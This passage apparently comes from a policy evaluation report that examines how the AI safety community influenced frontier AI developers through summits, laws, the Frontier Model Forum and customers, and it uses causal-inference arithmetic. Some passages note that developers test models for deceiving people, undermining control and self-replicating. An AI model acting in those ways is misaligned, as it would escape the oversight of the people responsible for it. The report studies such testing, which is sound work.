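The Forum also has origins outside the AI safety community. McKay noted in *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Establish Frontier Model Forum* that it launched a week after leading AI companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. The founders may have wanted to show that they were keeping their word, or to get ahead of regulators. Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, an analyst's note on the launch, predicted that the Forum would develop standards in the hope of influencing the regulations its members would later have to follow.

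The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress he would not advocate specific policy measures. In the same testimony, he urged policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels rather than create new ones, and called for clearer guidance on antitrust law. He also warned at length about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's without permission. Distillation is a safety problem because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and it is also a commercial problem for the Forum's members because competitors can partly copy their most valuable product. The Forum published a brief on distillation on 23 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic published a post on how to detect and prevent it.

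The Frontier Model Forum moved more slowly on autonomous AI, one of the community's oldest concerns. ARC Evals was testing whether models could replicate themselves in 2023, but in November 2024 the Forum still found no broad consensus on whether frameworks should cover increasingly autonomous systems. By April 2025 it was listing autonomous AI research among the abilities that developers typically test for, and said that some also test whether models can deceive people and undermine control. The Forum seems to adopt the community's ideas, but only once its six competing members can accept them.

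People worried about catastrophic risk have a different complaint, which is that outsiders can't tell how the Forum will enforce its information-sharing agreement, if at all, because the full agreement isn't public. A commenter made this point in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, part of an online discussion about sharing safety research. The commenter was still glad that the Forum exists, because a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers share a finding with rivals even when they wouldn't let them publish it.

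A body that works by consensus could also lower standards. The Forum argues for "harmonizing" how companies apply their frameworks, and Anthropic could use a shared standard to justify doing less than it does now. The difference between Anthropic and Meta would then shrink without Meta testing any more. There is no public sign that this has happened, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that practices spread only from the strongly tied developers to everyone else.

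### What enterprise customers ask about

A bank that buys access to an AI model has reason to ask whether the model will leak clients' data, treat loan applicants unfairly, give wrong answers or let hackers into the bank's systems. Banks would ask these questions even if the AI safety community had never existed, because the questions come from privacy and discrimination law, the wish for a product that works, and decades of corporate IT security. A bank has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a biological virus, because the harm would fall mostly on other people.

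The two kinds of question are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. A questionnaire might use "AI security" or "red-teaming" to cover both whether an outsider can trick a model into revealing a client's files, which is an ordinary security question, and whether the model can break into other companies' networks, which is a question about dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who counted every questionnaire that used these terms would credit the community with the work of corporate security departments.

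Some businesses have reasons to ask about severe risks. An insurer may have to pay if a developer's model harms third parties, and a cloud company that sells other developers' models could share the blame. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud marketplaces, also belong to the Forum. If Microsoft's terms required Mistral to report tests for biological risks, the requirement might have originated in the Forum and reached Mistral through the cloud contract.

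The available evidence on enterprise customers is mostly about concerns other than safety. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had to take them offline for everyone until the government lifted the order. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models for customers to run on their own premises, then received a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments, as its chief AI officer told reporters. These customers worried about losing access to a model. Cohere profits from that worry and so has reason to emphasize it, but nothing in its account suggests that they asked about dangerous capabilities. Demand for models that developers can neither monitor nor withdraw may even make severe misuse harder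 to stop.

Large customers have at least had contact with the community. NIST (2024), the American standards agency, listed Bank of America, Citigroup and the Cleveland Clinic as members of its AI safety consortium, alongside the Center for AI Safety and GovAI. But the consortium was very broad, and membership doesn't show that a bank has ever asked a developer for a biological test.

Certification could let the AI safety community influence developers through their customers. *Frontier AI auditing* proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety claims and award graded "AI Assurance Levels". A hospital that knew nothing about virology could then require a certain level from its suppliers. This is only a proposal, and it would influence developers through customers only if customers started to require certification.

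The customer channel is therefore unproven, but it may still exist. The evidence so far is a seller's account, a membership list and a proposal, while the procurement questionnaires, cloud terms, insurance policies and certification rules themselves remain unexamined. One contract in which a customer asked specifically about severe-risk testing, signed before the developer began such tests, would be stronger evidence for the channel than any number of general statements about trust.

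### Comparing the channels

The channels reached some developers at almost the same time. In early 2025 Meta faced the Paris deadline, belonged to the Forum and could anticipate European rules, so crediting its framework to each channel separately would count it three times. Laws reach a different set of developers from the other channels because their coverage depends partly on computing power. New York uses the same compute threshold as California, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

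| Channel | What it carried | To whom | From when | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summits and government institutes | Thresholds and a promise to publish a framework | 16 companies, later 20; a diluted version to 17 Chinese companies | Requests in 2023, pledge in May 2024 | Strong that community ideas shaped the pledge; weak that it changed testing |
| Laws | Duties to publish a framework or to assess and reduce severe risks | Developers above compute thresholds, with a revenue test for California's framework duty | August 2025 in the EU, January 2026 in California | Strong for California's text, moderate for the EU's; little yet on testing |
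| Frontier Model Forum | Thresholds, testing methods and private information about risks | Six members; published guides to anyone | First evaluation guide in July 2024, framework guide that November | Strong that the guides carry community ideas; weak that they changed testing |
| Enterprise customers | Mainly concerns about privacy, reliability, security and control | Developers that sell to businesses | No date established for severe-risk testing | Unproven; contracts and questionnaires not examined |

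## Checking whether any developer was left untouched

A single developer that the AI safety community had not influenced through any channel would provide the untreated case needed when comparing developers with strong and weak ties to the community. To find one, an evaluator has to check companies individually, because a company outside the Frontier Model Forum may have signed the Seoul commitments, and one that signed nothing may have hired its head of safety from Anthropic.

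### Seven checks

For each developer, the evaluator should ask:

1. Has it signed a safety pledge, such as the Seoul commitments or the Chinese commitments of December 2024?
2. Does it belong to the Frontier Model Forum, or receive information from it?
3. Does a law require it to assess severe risks or publish a framework? This can depend on where it sells its models, how much computing power it used and how much it earns.
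4. Has anyone from the community advised it or helped to write its policies?
5. Has it hired people from the community or from a strongly tied developer?
6. Has a government tested its models, and did the company take part or see the results?
7. Does its framework share distinctive wording with an earlier one?

Each answer needs a date, since advice that a company received in 2026 can't explain a test it ran in 2024. Evaluators also need to be able to answer "unknown". If they record unknowns as "no", they will classify many developers as untouched merely because companies publish so little about some of these topics. Companies publish least about hiring. Checking it means going through employment histories person by person, and a company's safety documents rarely help.

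The wording check works best on unusual phrases. Excerpts collected by METR show that Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels" and that Amazon later used "Critical Capability Thresholds" in its own. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, but Amazon could have taken the phrase from Google's published policy or from Google's staff at the Forum. Shared revisions are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Meta may have followed the others, or all four may have responded to the same competition.

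### Who has published a framework

The obvious starting point is METR's list of companies with published frameworks, which had twelve entries in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six companies had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now Z.ai. Of the other two signatories, IBM had instead published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on users' devices.

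All twelve companies with frameworks had signed the Seoul commitments. This fits the idea that the commitments mattered, but the signatories included most of the leading Western developers, which were the most likely to write frameworks anyway.

The twelve frameworks also differ widely. METR checked them for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Meta, Microsoft and G42 included all nine, as did the three strongly tied developers. xAI included six, NVIDIA and Naver five, and Cohere four. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a framework with all nine could still be vague about every one of them.

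According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks by June 2026, while Mistral and Z.ai still had published none. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul text, had published none either. The Institute does not grade 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, so the latest clear record of their status is METR's entry from December 2025.

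### Help from METR and SaferAI

Two community organisations helped build G42's framework, even though G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, far from the community's main centres, and doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. G42 states that it built the framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI is a nonprofit that grades AI companies' risk management.

G42 named two capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, help with biological weapons and offensive hacking, and said it might later add autonomous operation and manipulation. It set out four levels of safeguards for deploying a model and four for protecting its weights. G42 may release the weights openly at the lowest security level, while the third level requires encryption and access controls that involve several people. A governance board oversees the policy, which G42 planned to phase in over more than a year.

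On this evidence G42 arguably belongs with the strongly tied developers. It scored nine out of nine on METR's elements, which is not very surprising, since METR helped with the policy and chose the elements. (SaferAI has a similar conflict, because its staff scored G42's framework along with the other eleven in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.) G42 had already promised in Seoul to publish a framework and would presumably have written one without help, so METR and SaferAI probably affected the framework's content more than G42's decision to write one. The policy document also doesn't show which tests the company has run since.

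METR can also influence companies that never contact it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers whose models lag well behind the best ones. It starts with three cheap checks on the developer's most advanced model:

- It scores below the best models of early 2024 (METR's example) on general benchmarks.
- It scores well below both those models and human experts on benchmarks for risky subjects. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for instance, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scored 57%, and the developer fills in a lower limit of its own.
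- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If the model fails any check, the developer has to start much more demanding tests, such as trials with novices. It repeats its evaluations at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective computing power of the last one it tested. If it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is good enough, it halts frontier development.

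METR was still linking to the template in November 2026, though it calls such drafts illustrative and does not recommend them. A company could download the template and fill it in without telling anyone. The wording check might catch that, because two companies are unlikely to come up with the phrase "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" separately, but it would miss a company that took only the idea of starting with tests that take less effort. The template cites a paper from December 2024, so no company could have copied it into a framework published before then.

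The easy checks would not be enough for some of the developers METR might have had in mind. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, is far ahead of early-2024 models, even if it lags the frontier by as much as CAISI estimates.

### Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI

In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai issued guidance on open-weight models with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on catastrophic risks from frontier AI and so fits the definition of the community. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. Under the framework, developers can release the weights of green-zone models in full. They should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, for example by giving vetted researchers access first, and suspend the release of red-zone models.

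Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and attackers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for models kept on a company's own servers. They also want developers to try removing the safeguards from their own models by retraining them before release, to learn the worst that somebody else could do with them.

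The document does not appear to bind Z.ai. Tse and colleagues write about what developers in general should do, without promising that Z.ai will do it. Five of the eight named contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai. The red and yellow lines come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. METR would therefore have little reason to move Z.ai onto its list of companies with a framework.

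According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The evidence is a statement the company posted on social media in August 2026. If it's accurate, Z.ai did roughly what the guidance would recommend for a yellow-zone model, three months before the guidance came out. Concordia AI may have suggested the staged release, but Z.ai might also have been reacting to American tests of its previous model or to pressure from Chinese officials.

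Z.ai has clearly been exposed to the AI safety community, whatever caused the staged release. It signed the Seoul text, its staff wrote a risk framework with an organisation from that community, and they thank participants in a Shanghai workshop that Concordia AI ran with FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit.

### Frameworks about other risks

Cohere and NVIDIA responded to the Seoul pledge with frameworks centred on risks in particular domains. According to METR, Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and most of these risks would concern a customer such as a bank. The framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. It scored lowest in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, with 8% compared with Anthropic's 34%.

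NVIDIA's framework is closer to what the community had in mind. It lists hacking and weapons of mass destruction as possible risks, alongside manipulation and unlawful discrimination on a large scale. The risks NVIDIA considers for a model depend on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. METR found that the framework includes conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds.

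It is hard to tell how much the community influenced these documents. The pledge probably explains why Cohere has a document called a frontier framework, but even without the pledge, the company's lawyers and security staff could have written most of its contents for customers. Evaluators should not record Cohere as untreated. They will record it as a success for the community if they count published frameworks, and as a failure if they look for commitments to test whether models can help with biological weapons.

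### What DeepSeek may have tested in private

DeepSeek may have tested its models for dangerous capabilities, although it looks like a company the community never reached because it did not sign the Seoul text and its model documentation mentions no such tests. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) relays a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not comment.

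*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says the tests reportedly covered self-replication and offensive hacking. Chang and Hsiao say the tests' scope and timing are unknown. Both accounts may rely on the same newspaper story, so they don't necessarily corroborate each other.

If the story is true, DeepSeek's documentation is a poor guide to its practice. Chang and Hsiao give a plausible reason for the silence. American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money, but a Chinese company that publicizes its models' dangers may have trouble with regulators and investors.

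If DeepSeek tested for self-replication, the idea could have come from the AI safety community or from the Chinese government. ARC Evals was running such tests in 2023, and few corporate customers would think to ask for one. But China's internet regulator has also warned, in its AI safety framework, that a model might seek outside resources to copy itself. The Future of Life Institute describes a draft Shanghai standard that lists self-replication as a high-risk capability, along with help with biological and chemical weapons. The standard's detailed requirement covers only cyberattacks. Chinese companies often follow drafts before they become binding.

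China's binding rules require developers of public-facing models to register them and pass a security assessment, but Zhang and colleagues explain that officials look mainly at matters such as socialist values, discrimination and individual rights.

Chinese institutions have also tested the models themselves. In November 2025, the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on fifteen code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and judged two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. According to Zhang and colleagues, the report refers to risk frameworks from Britain, the EU and the major AI developers.

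*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for hacking, deception and self-replication in models from Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. It cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI on what frontier risks are. The laboratory had earlier warned that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models might replicate themselves. As with CAISI's tests, most of the Chinese developers did not have to cooperate, but any of them could read the results.

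### Eleven developers against the checklist

The table below omits the check for Frontier Model Forum membership, because Meta is the only member among the developers listed, and the check for hiring, because it requires going through employment records. "Not known" means that the answer could be yes.

| Developer | Pledge signed | Law on severe risks | Outside advisers, test material or tests | Government tests | Own framework, with METR's count of elements |
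|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Seoul | EU, probably California | Other Forum members | Not known | Yes, 9 of 9 |
| xAI | Seoul | EU, probably California | SecureBio's virology questions | Not known | Yes, 6 of 9 |
| G42 | Seoul | Depends on its models | METR and SaferAI | Not known | Yes, 9 of 9 |
| Cohere | Seoul | Depends on its models | Not known | Not known | Yes, 4 of 9 |
| NVIDIA | Seoul, from February 2025 | Depends on its models | Not known | Not known | Yes, 5 of 9 |
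| Mistral | Seoul | EU | Not known | Not known | None by June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Seoul | EU, if it sells large models there | Concordia AI and FAR.AI | US, Chinese institute | General guidance only, November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | EU, if it sells large models there | Shanghai AI Laboratory | US, Chinese institute | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Chinese | EU, if it sells large models there | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese institute | None by June 2026 |
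| MiniMax | Seoul, from February 2025 | EU, if it sells large models there | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not known | None by December 2025 |
| Moonshot | Not Seoul; Chinese pledge not known | EU, if it sells large models there | Shanghai AI Laboratory | US, UK | Not on METR's list in December 2025 |

Every developer has at least one definite contact with ideas that the community helped to spread, but some contacts are much stronger than others. METR worked with G42 on its policy, while Alibaba's clearest contacts are a laboratory's tests of its models and a Chinese pledge that left out the community's most distinctive demand. It would therefore be a mistake to score each company's exposure by counting its entries, because one adviser who helps write a policy may matter more than several public documents that nobody at the company reads.

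### Companies that heard and did nothing

Of the companies in the table, Mistral looks the most like a developer that the AI safety community never influenced. The Future of Life Institute gave it the lowest score of the nine companies it graded, and reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.

Mistral promised the British and South Korean governments a safety framework and signed the EU's code of practice, so the community's ideas reached the company, even though it has done little with them in public. It therefore doesn't count as an untreated developer, just as a patient who takes the drug in a trial and stays ill doesn't count as part of the placebo group.

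If the community had no effect on Mistral, then Mistral behaves as it would have without the community, and its behaviour is the evidence we want. But a lack of published tests can't establish that the effect was zero. Mistral may have a framework that only the EU's regulator has seen. The effect could also be negative, if Mistral's leaders found the warnings exaggerated and took less interest in severe risks than they would have otherwise.

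Even if the AI safety community had no effect on Mistral, Mistral would be a poor stand-in for OpenAI. The unresponsive group excludes companies that heard the same message and acted on it, such as G42, so those left in it are the hardest to persuade. An evaluator who treats them as typical will misjudge what other developers would have done without the community's influence. The next section examines this bias.

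A company without a framework may also be slow to publish one. NVIDIA joined the Seoul pledge in February 2025, and METR still listed it among the signatories without a framework that March, but it had published one by December. An evaluator who cited NVIDIA as an uninfluenced developer in the spring would have had to withdraw the example within nine months. MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the pledge with NVIDIA, could still publish frameworks too.

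### The best candidates for an untreated developer

Among developers with highly capable models, Moonshot comes closest to being untouched. It did not sign the Seoul text, does not belong to the Forum and was not on METR's list. It may have signed the Chinese commitments. It is not one of the four companies that Zhang and colleagues name from the first seventeen signatories, but it could be among the other thirteen or the five more that signed an updated version in July 2025. Under the updated version, companies are supposed to do more to assess how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields".

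Government testing is the main reason not to count Moonshot as untouched. The American and British institutes have published tests of its models, which Moonshot had reason to read. Moonshot may have been close to untouched before CAISI first tested one of its models in November 2025. Chinese officials had already listed weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among AI's risks in guidance from September 2024, but they may have reached these concerns without the AI safety community's help. If so, their guidance would not count as exposure.

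State-linked developers don't provide a clear example of an untouched developer either. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, signed the Seoul text. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote a framework with Concordia AI and tests other developers' models, so it spreads the community's ideas and can't count as untouched by them. Military laboratories might have had less contact with the community than any other developer, but outsiders can't see what they test. Governments that took advice from the community could also have passed it on to their own laboratories.

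Small companies are the most likely to have had no contact with the AI safety community. A start-up with twenty employees, modest models and customers in one country could easily have signed nothing, hired nobody from the community and attracted no attention from governments. But its models would probably be too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon, so it would have little reason to test for that, with or without the community's influence. The absence of such tests at the start-up is therefore not evidence of what OpenAI would have done without that influence.

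Small companies also often build on models that others have released. A company that adapts an Alibaba or Meta model inherits that developer's training choices and any safeguards. And a start-up that begins to worry about severe risks can fill in METR's template. An evaluator would have to ask the start-up whether it had read the template, because the public record would not show it.

### When faint exposure can count as none

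Requiring a developer with no exposure at all may seem too strict. People in the placebo group of a drug trial read health advice in newspapers, and doctors still learn from the trial. If a Moonshot engineer once skimmed Anthropic's policy and forgot about it, calling the company "treated" is pedantic. By that standard, nobody could compare groups to evaluate a policy that had been in the news. It would be more practical to ignore slight exposure and compare the developers that the community influenced heavily with those it barely reached.

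It is reasonable to treat a developer as unexposed to some practices if its staff have only read about them. A trial of whether a model helps novices do laboratory work needs volunteers, laboratory space and probably months of effort, so reading about one is unlikely to make a company run its own. Running a public biology benchmark takes much less effort, and one engineer who has read one METR document could start doing it. For benchmarks, and for publishing a short framework, even slight exposure may be enough to change what a company does.

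The evaluator should also decide which companies count as faintly exposed before looking at what they test. Otherwise the evaluator could easily call DeepSeek faintly exposed because it reports no tests, then cite its lack of tests as evidence of the community's influence elsewhere. To prevent this, someone who doesn't know which companies test could fill in the checklist.

Faint exposure also matters less when the gap between developers is large. Suppose the strongly tied developers run ten kinds of test on average and the faintly exposed ones run two, and the evaluator is confident that faint exposure accounts for at most one of those two. The gap between strongly tied developers and wholly unexposed ones would then be between eight and nine, so ignoring the exposure does little harm. If the averages are four and two, that gap is between two and three, and ignoring the exposure could understate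 it by a third. The evaluator can't get the limit on faint exposure's effect from the comparison and needs other evidence for it, such as interviews with staff about why they started a test.

A funder who wants to know only what advisers and staff add inside companies can use comparison companies that were subject to the same pledges and laws, as long as those companies had no such advisers or staff. G42 would fail this test because METR and SaferAI advised it. Cohere might pass, but someone would first have to check whom it hired and who advised it.

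An evaluator measuring the community's total influence could probably best justify ignoring faint exposure for Moonshot before November 2025, and only when studying expensive practices such as trials with volunteers. The evaluator would still need the full list of Chinese signatories and the employment histories of Moonshot's safety staff.

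## Working out what a contaminated comparison measures

Every developer on the checklist has had some contact with ideas that the AI safety community helped to spread. We can still use a few lines of algebra to work out what the gap between developers with strong and weak ties to that community measures.

### The three parts of the gap

Take the share of developers that test for dangerous capabilities. The derivation uses four shares:

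- A(strong) is the share of strongly tied developers that test in the actual world.
- A(weak) is the share of weakly tied developers that test in the actual world.
- N(strong) is the share of those same strongly tied developers that would test in the no-community world.
- N(weak) is the share of those same weakly tied developers that would test in the no-community world.

Anyone with good enough data can observe A(strong) and A(weak), and the observed gap is A(strong) − A(weak). Nobody can observe N(strong) or N(weak), but they define the three quantities that make up the gap:

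- T = A(strong) − N(strong) is the community's total effect on strongly tied developers, through every channel.
- S = A(weak) − N(weak) is the spillover effect on weakly tied developers.
- B = N(strong) − N(weak) is the difference that the two groups would have had in the no-community world.

It follows that A(strong) = N(strong) + T and A(weak) = N(weak) + S. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

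**Observed gap = T − S + B**

S is the contamination and B is the selection. This is only arithmetic, so it holds whatever the shares are. Treating the gap as the community's effect on strongly tied developers means assuming that S and B are both zero. The answer is also right if S and B are equal, because they cancel, but an evaluator couldn't tell this from the gap.

### Twelve developers and two histories

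Suppose there are 12 developers. Four are strongly tied to the AI safety community, and each has a 90% chance of testing. The other eight are weakly tied, and each has a 50% chance. On average, 3.6 + 4 = 7.6 developers test, and the gap between the two groups is 40 percentage points.

Perhaps hardly anyone outside the community cared about these risks, and without the community each developer would have had only a 10% chance of testing. In that case, the community raised the chance by 80 percentage points for the four strongly tied developers and, through summits, laws and industry bodies, by 40 points for the eight weakly tied ones. The average effect across all 12 is (4 × 80 + 8 × 40) / 12 = 53.3 points.

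Or perhaps the security services had noticed the same dangers, and governments would have brought every developer to 50% without the community. In that case, the community raised the strongly tied developers by 40 points and had no effect on the rest. The average effect is (4 × 40 + 8 × 0) / 12 = 13.3 points.

The same data fit both histories, and the effect is four times as large in one as in the other. Other starting points fit just as well:

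| Chance of testing in the no-community world | Effect on strongly tied (T) | Spillover on weakly tied (S) | Observed gap | Average effect on all 12 | Extra developers testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 40 | 40 | 53.3 | 6.4 |
| 30% | 60 | 20 | 40 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 40 | 0 | 40 | 13.3 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 30 | −10 | 40 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

Celli and colleagues call the average over everyone the population average policy effect and consider it arguably the most relevant one for policy. Here it is 63.3% (the average chance of testing in the actual world) minus the chance in the no-community world, and the calculation doesn't use the gap.

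More data of the same kind would not help much. With only 12 developers, chance gives the gap a standard deviation of about 23 points if each developer decides independently. Data on 1,200 developers would remove nearly all of that noise, but the evaluator still would not know which row of the table was true.

The same problem affects the real comparison from the start of this report. All three strongly tied developers reported biological and cyber tests, and two of the six weakly tied ones did, a gap of 67 percentage points. If none of the nine would have tested without the community, the community accounts for all five that did. If a third of each group would have tested anyway, the community accounts for two.

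### The same result in economics

Economists often deal with selection by looking at changes over time. In a difference-in-differences study, they measure two groups before and after a policy, then subtract the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group. This cancels any fixed difference between the groups. The part of B that remains is the difference in how much the groups would have changed without the policy. Economists usually assume this difference is zero, an assumption they call parallel trends.

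Mealli and Viviens (2025) prove in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* that, under parallel trends, such a study measures the total effect on the treated group minus the spillover effect on the untreated group, or T − S in the notation above. This holds even if we don't know how the policy affects the untreated group. A positive result could mean that the policy raised the outcome in both groups, lowered it in both, or raised it in the treated group and lowered it in the untreated group. A result of zero could mean that the policy did nothing or changed both groups by the same amount.

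Their example is David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Card and Krueger surveyed fast food restaurants in both states before the rise and again seven or eight months after it. Average employment per restaurant, in full-time equivalents, rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. The difference between the two changes is 2.75 workers, and Card and Krueger concluded that the higher minimum wage had increased employment.

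But most of the 2.75 comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. Mealli and Viviens point out that some Pennsylvanians may have crossed the border for better pay and left restaurants at home short of staff. If employment would otherwise have stayed constant in both states, the policy added 0.59 workers per restaurant in New Jersey and removed 2.16 in Pennsylvania. The policy may even have reduced employment in both states, but by more in Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger's conclusion may still be right, but it depends on an assumption about Pennsylvania that their data can't support.

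No AI company had published a frontier safety framework before September 2023, so both groups started from zero and today's gap between them is already a difference in differences. That accounts for any fixed difference between the groups, but it doesn't make parallel trends plausible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were building some of the most capable models, so they would probably have had reason to write such policies sooner than Mistral or Alibaba even without the community.

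### When the gap is too small

Subtracting T from both sides of the formula shows that the simple reading is off by B − S. The gap therefore understates the effect on strongly tied developers whenever the spillover, S, is larger than B, the difference the groups would have had anyway.

Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, describes a case where this may have happened. Empowerment Zones were an American programme that encouraged businesses to move into poor neighbourhoods. One team of economists compared the zones with census tracts less than 1,000 feet outside them and found no statistically significant effect. Another team compared the zones with areas that had qualified for the programme but failed to get funding, most of them far away, and found a significant fall in poverty. Butts notes that both results make sense if the programme also helped people who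 lived just outside the zones. The nearby tracts were chosen because they were similar to the zones, but being so close also made them the most likely to benefit from the programme.

An AI evaluator would have the same problem when comparing Google DeepMind with Meta. The economists could at least look for comparison units further away. Butts's method for removing the bias requires spillovers to fade with geographical, commercial or social distance, so that some comparison units are unaffected. But a developer in Hangzhou can read a published framework as easily as one in San Francisco. Celli and colleagues add that the evaluator must also be able to tell which units are unaffected. Where every unit has had some exposure and nobody knows how much, they find that comparisons between units cannot recover any of the effects they define. They use forecasts instead, which the section on estimating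 influence without an untreated group discusses.

Whether the gap is too small also depends on which effect the evaluator wants to measure. In the 30% row of the table, the gap of 40 is below the 60-point effect on strongly tied developers but above the 33.3-point average for all 12. With four strongly tied developers, eight weakly tied ones and no selection, the gap overstates the average whenever the spillover is less than 40% of the effect on strongly tied developers. So an evaluator who argues that contamination makes the gap "conservative" has to specify which effect it underestimates.

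### When the gap is too large

Spillovers can also be negative, because some companies may define themselves against the AI safety community. Mistral's leaders, for instance, have sometimes dismissed frontier risk, and a company that wants customers to see it as the sensible alternative to alarmists has a reason not to publish tests for catastrophic risks. In the last row of the table, every developer would have had a 60% chance of testing if the community had not existed, and the weakly tied developers' chance fell to 50% in reaction to it. The gap between strongly and weakly tied developers is still 40 points, but the true effect on strongly tied developers is only 30 points, and the average effect on the industry is close to zero.

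Negative spillovers can occur without any hostility. Few people know how to run a serious biological evaluation, so each one that Anthropic hires is one fewer for Cohere to hire. A developer some way behind the frontier might also read Anthropic's results, conclude that its own weaker model must be safe, and skip the tests.

Competition over a fixed supply has the same effect in other fields. Mealli and Viviens discuss a study of California's 1998 ban on affirmative action that used students from outside the underrepresented minorities as the comparison group. The ban probably improved some of those students' chances of admission, because places that minority students lost went to others. The gap between the groups counted the same places twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The study's defence was that the comparison group was about four times as large, so the gain per student was much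 smaller than the loss. The same argument helps a little with AI staff if weakly tied developers outnumber strongly tied ones, since the loss of one specialist is then spread over more companies.

Randomisation would not settle the direction of the spillover either. Vazquez-Bare (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments*, discusses a programme in Bogotá that chose children by lottery and paid their families if the children attended school. In 1,594 households more than one child had registered, so some children who lost had a brother or sister who won. The extra money might have helped parents send all their children to school, or it might have led them to concentrate on the child whose attendance earned the payment, perhaps at the expense of the others. A researcher can't tell which happened just from knowing that the lottery was fair.

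For frameworks, I expect the spillover to be positive on balance, since it is hard to believe that Naver or G42 would have published a framework if the community had not existed. It is much less clear whether the spillover exceeds B. For testing, there is so little evidence on weakly tied developers that it is somewhat uncertain even whether the spillover is positive or negative.

The sign of the effect on strongly tied developers is easier to work out. Mealli and Viviens show that, under parallel trends, it matches the sign of the gap if the effect on the treated group is at least as large in magnitude as the spillover. They give the example of a new mine whose pollution spreads across the region but harms the people living next to it most. The condition seems reasonable here, because an adviser who helps write a company's policy probably has more effect than a summit that the company's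 lobbyists attended. With no selection, the gap in the 12-developer example would mislead us about the sign only if more than 90% of developers would have tested without the community and the community discouraged both groups from testing. I don't think anyone believes that, and the dispute is instead about the size of the effect.

### What ties add while governments act

A contaminated gap can still answer a narrower question, about the direct effect of ties while governments act.

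Suppose again that, without the community, every developer would have had a 10% chance of testing. Ties alone would have raised the strongly tied developers to 85%, and the other channels added only 5 points, bringing them to 90%, because few of these companies still needed persuading. The same channels raised the weakly tied developers from 10% to 50%. The gap between the two groups is 75 + 5 − 40 = 40 points.

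The gap is far below the 75 points that ties add when governments do nothing. But a funder who takes the pledges and laws as given needs what Butts calls the switching effect, the result of changing one unit's treatment while everything around it stays the same. If losing its ties would lower a strongly tied developer's chance of testing from 90% to 50%, with the same pledges and laws in place, the switching effect is 40 points, which equals the gap.

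This works only if the pledges and laws affect both groups equally and the groups are alike in other ways. Butts considers equal exposure hard to assume in practice, because the researcher has to know how exposure works to match on it. California's revenue threshold alone makes exposure unequal for some pairs of AI companies.

### The heart trial whose control group improved

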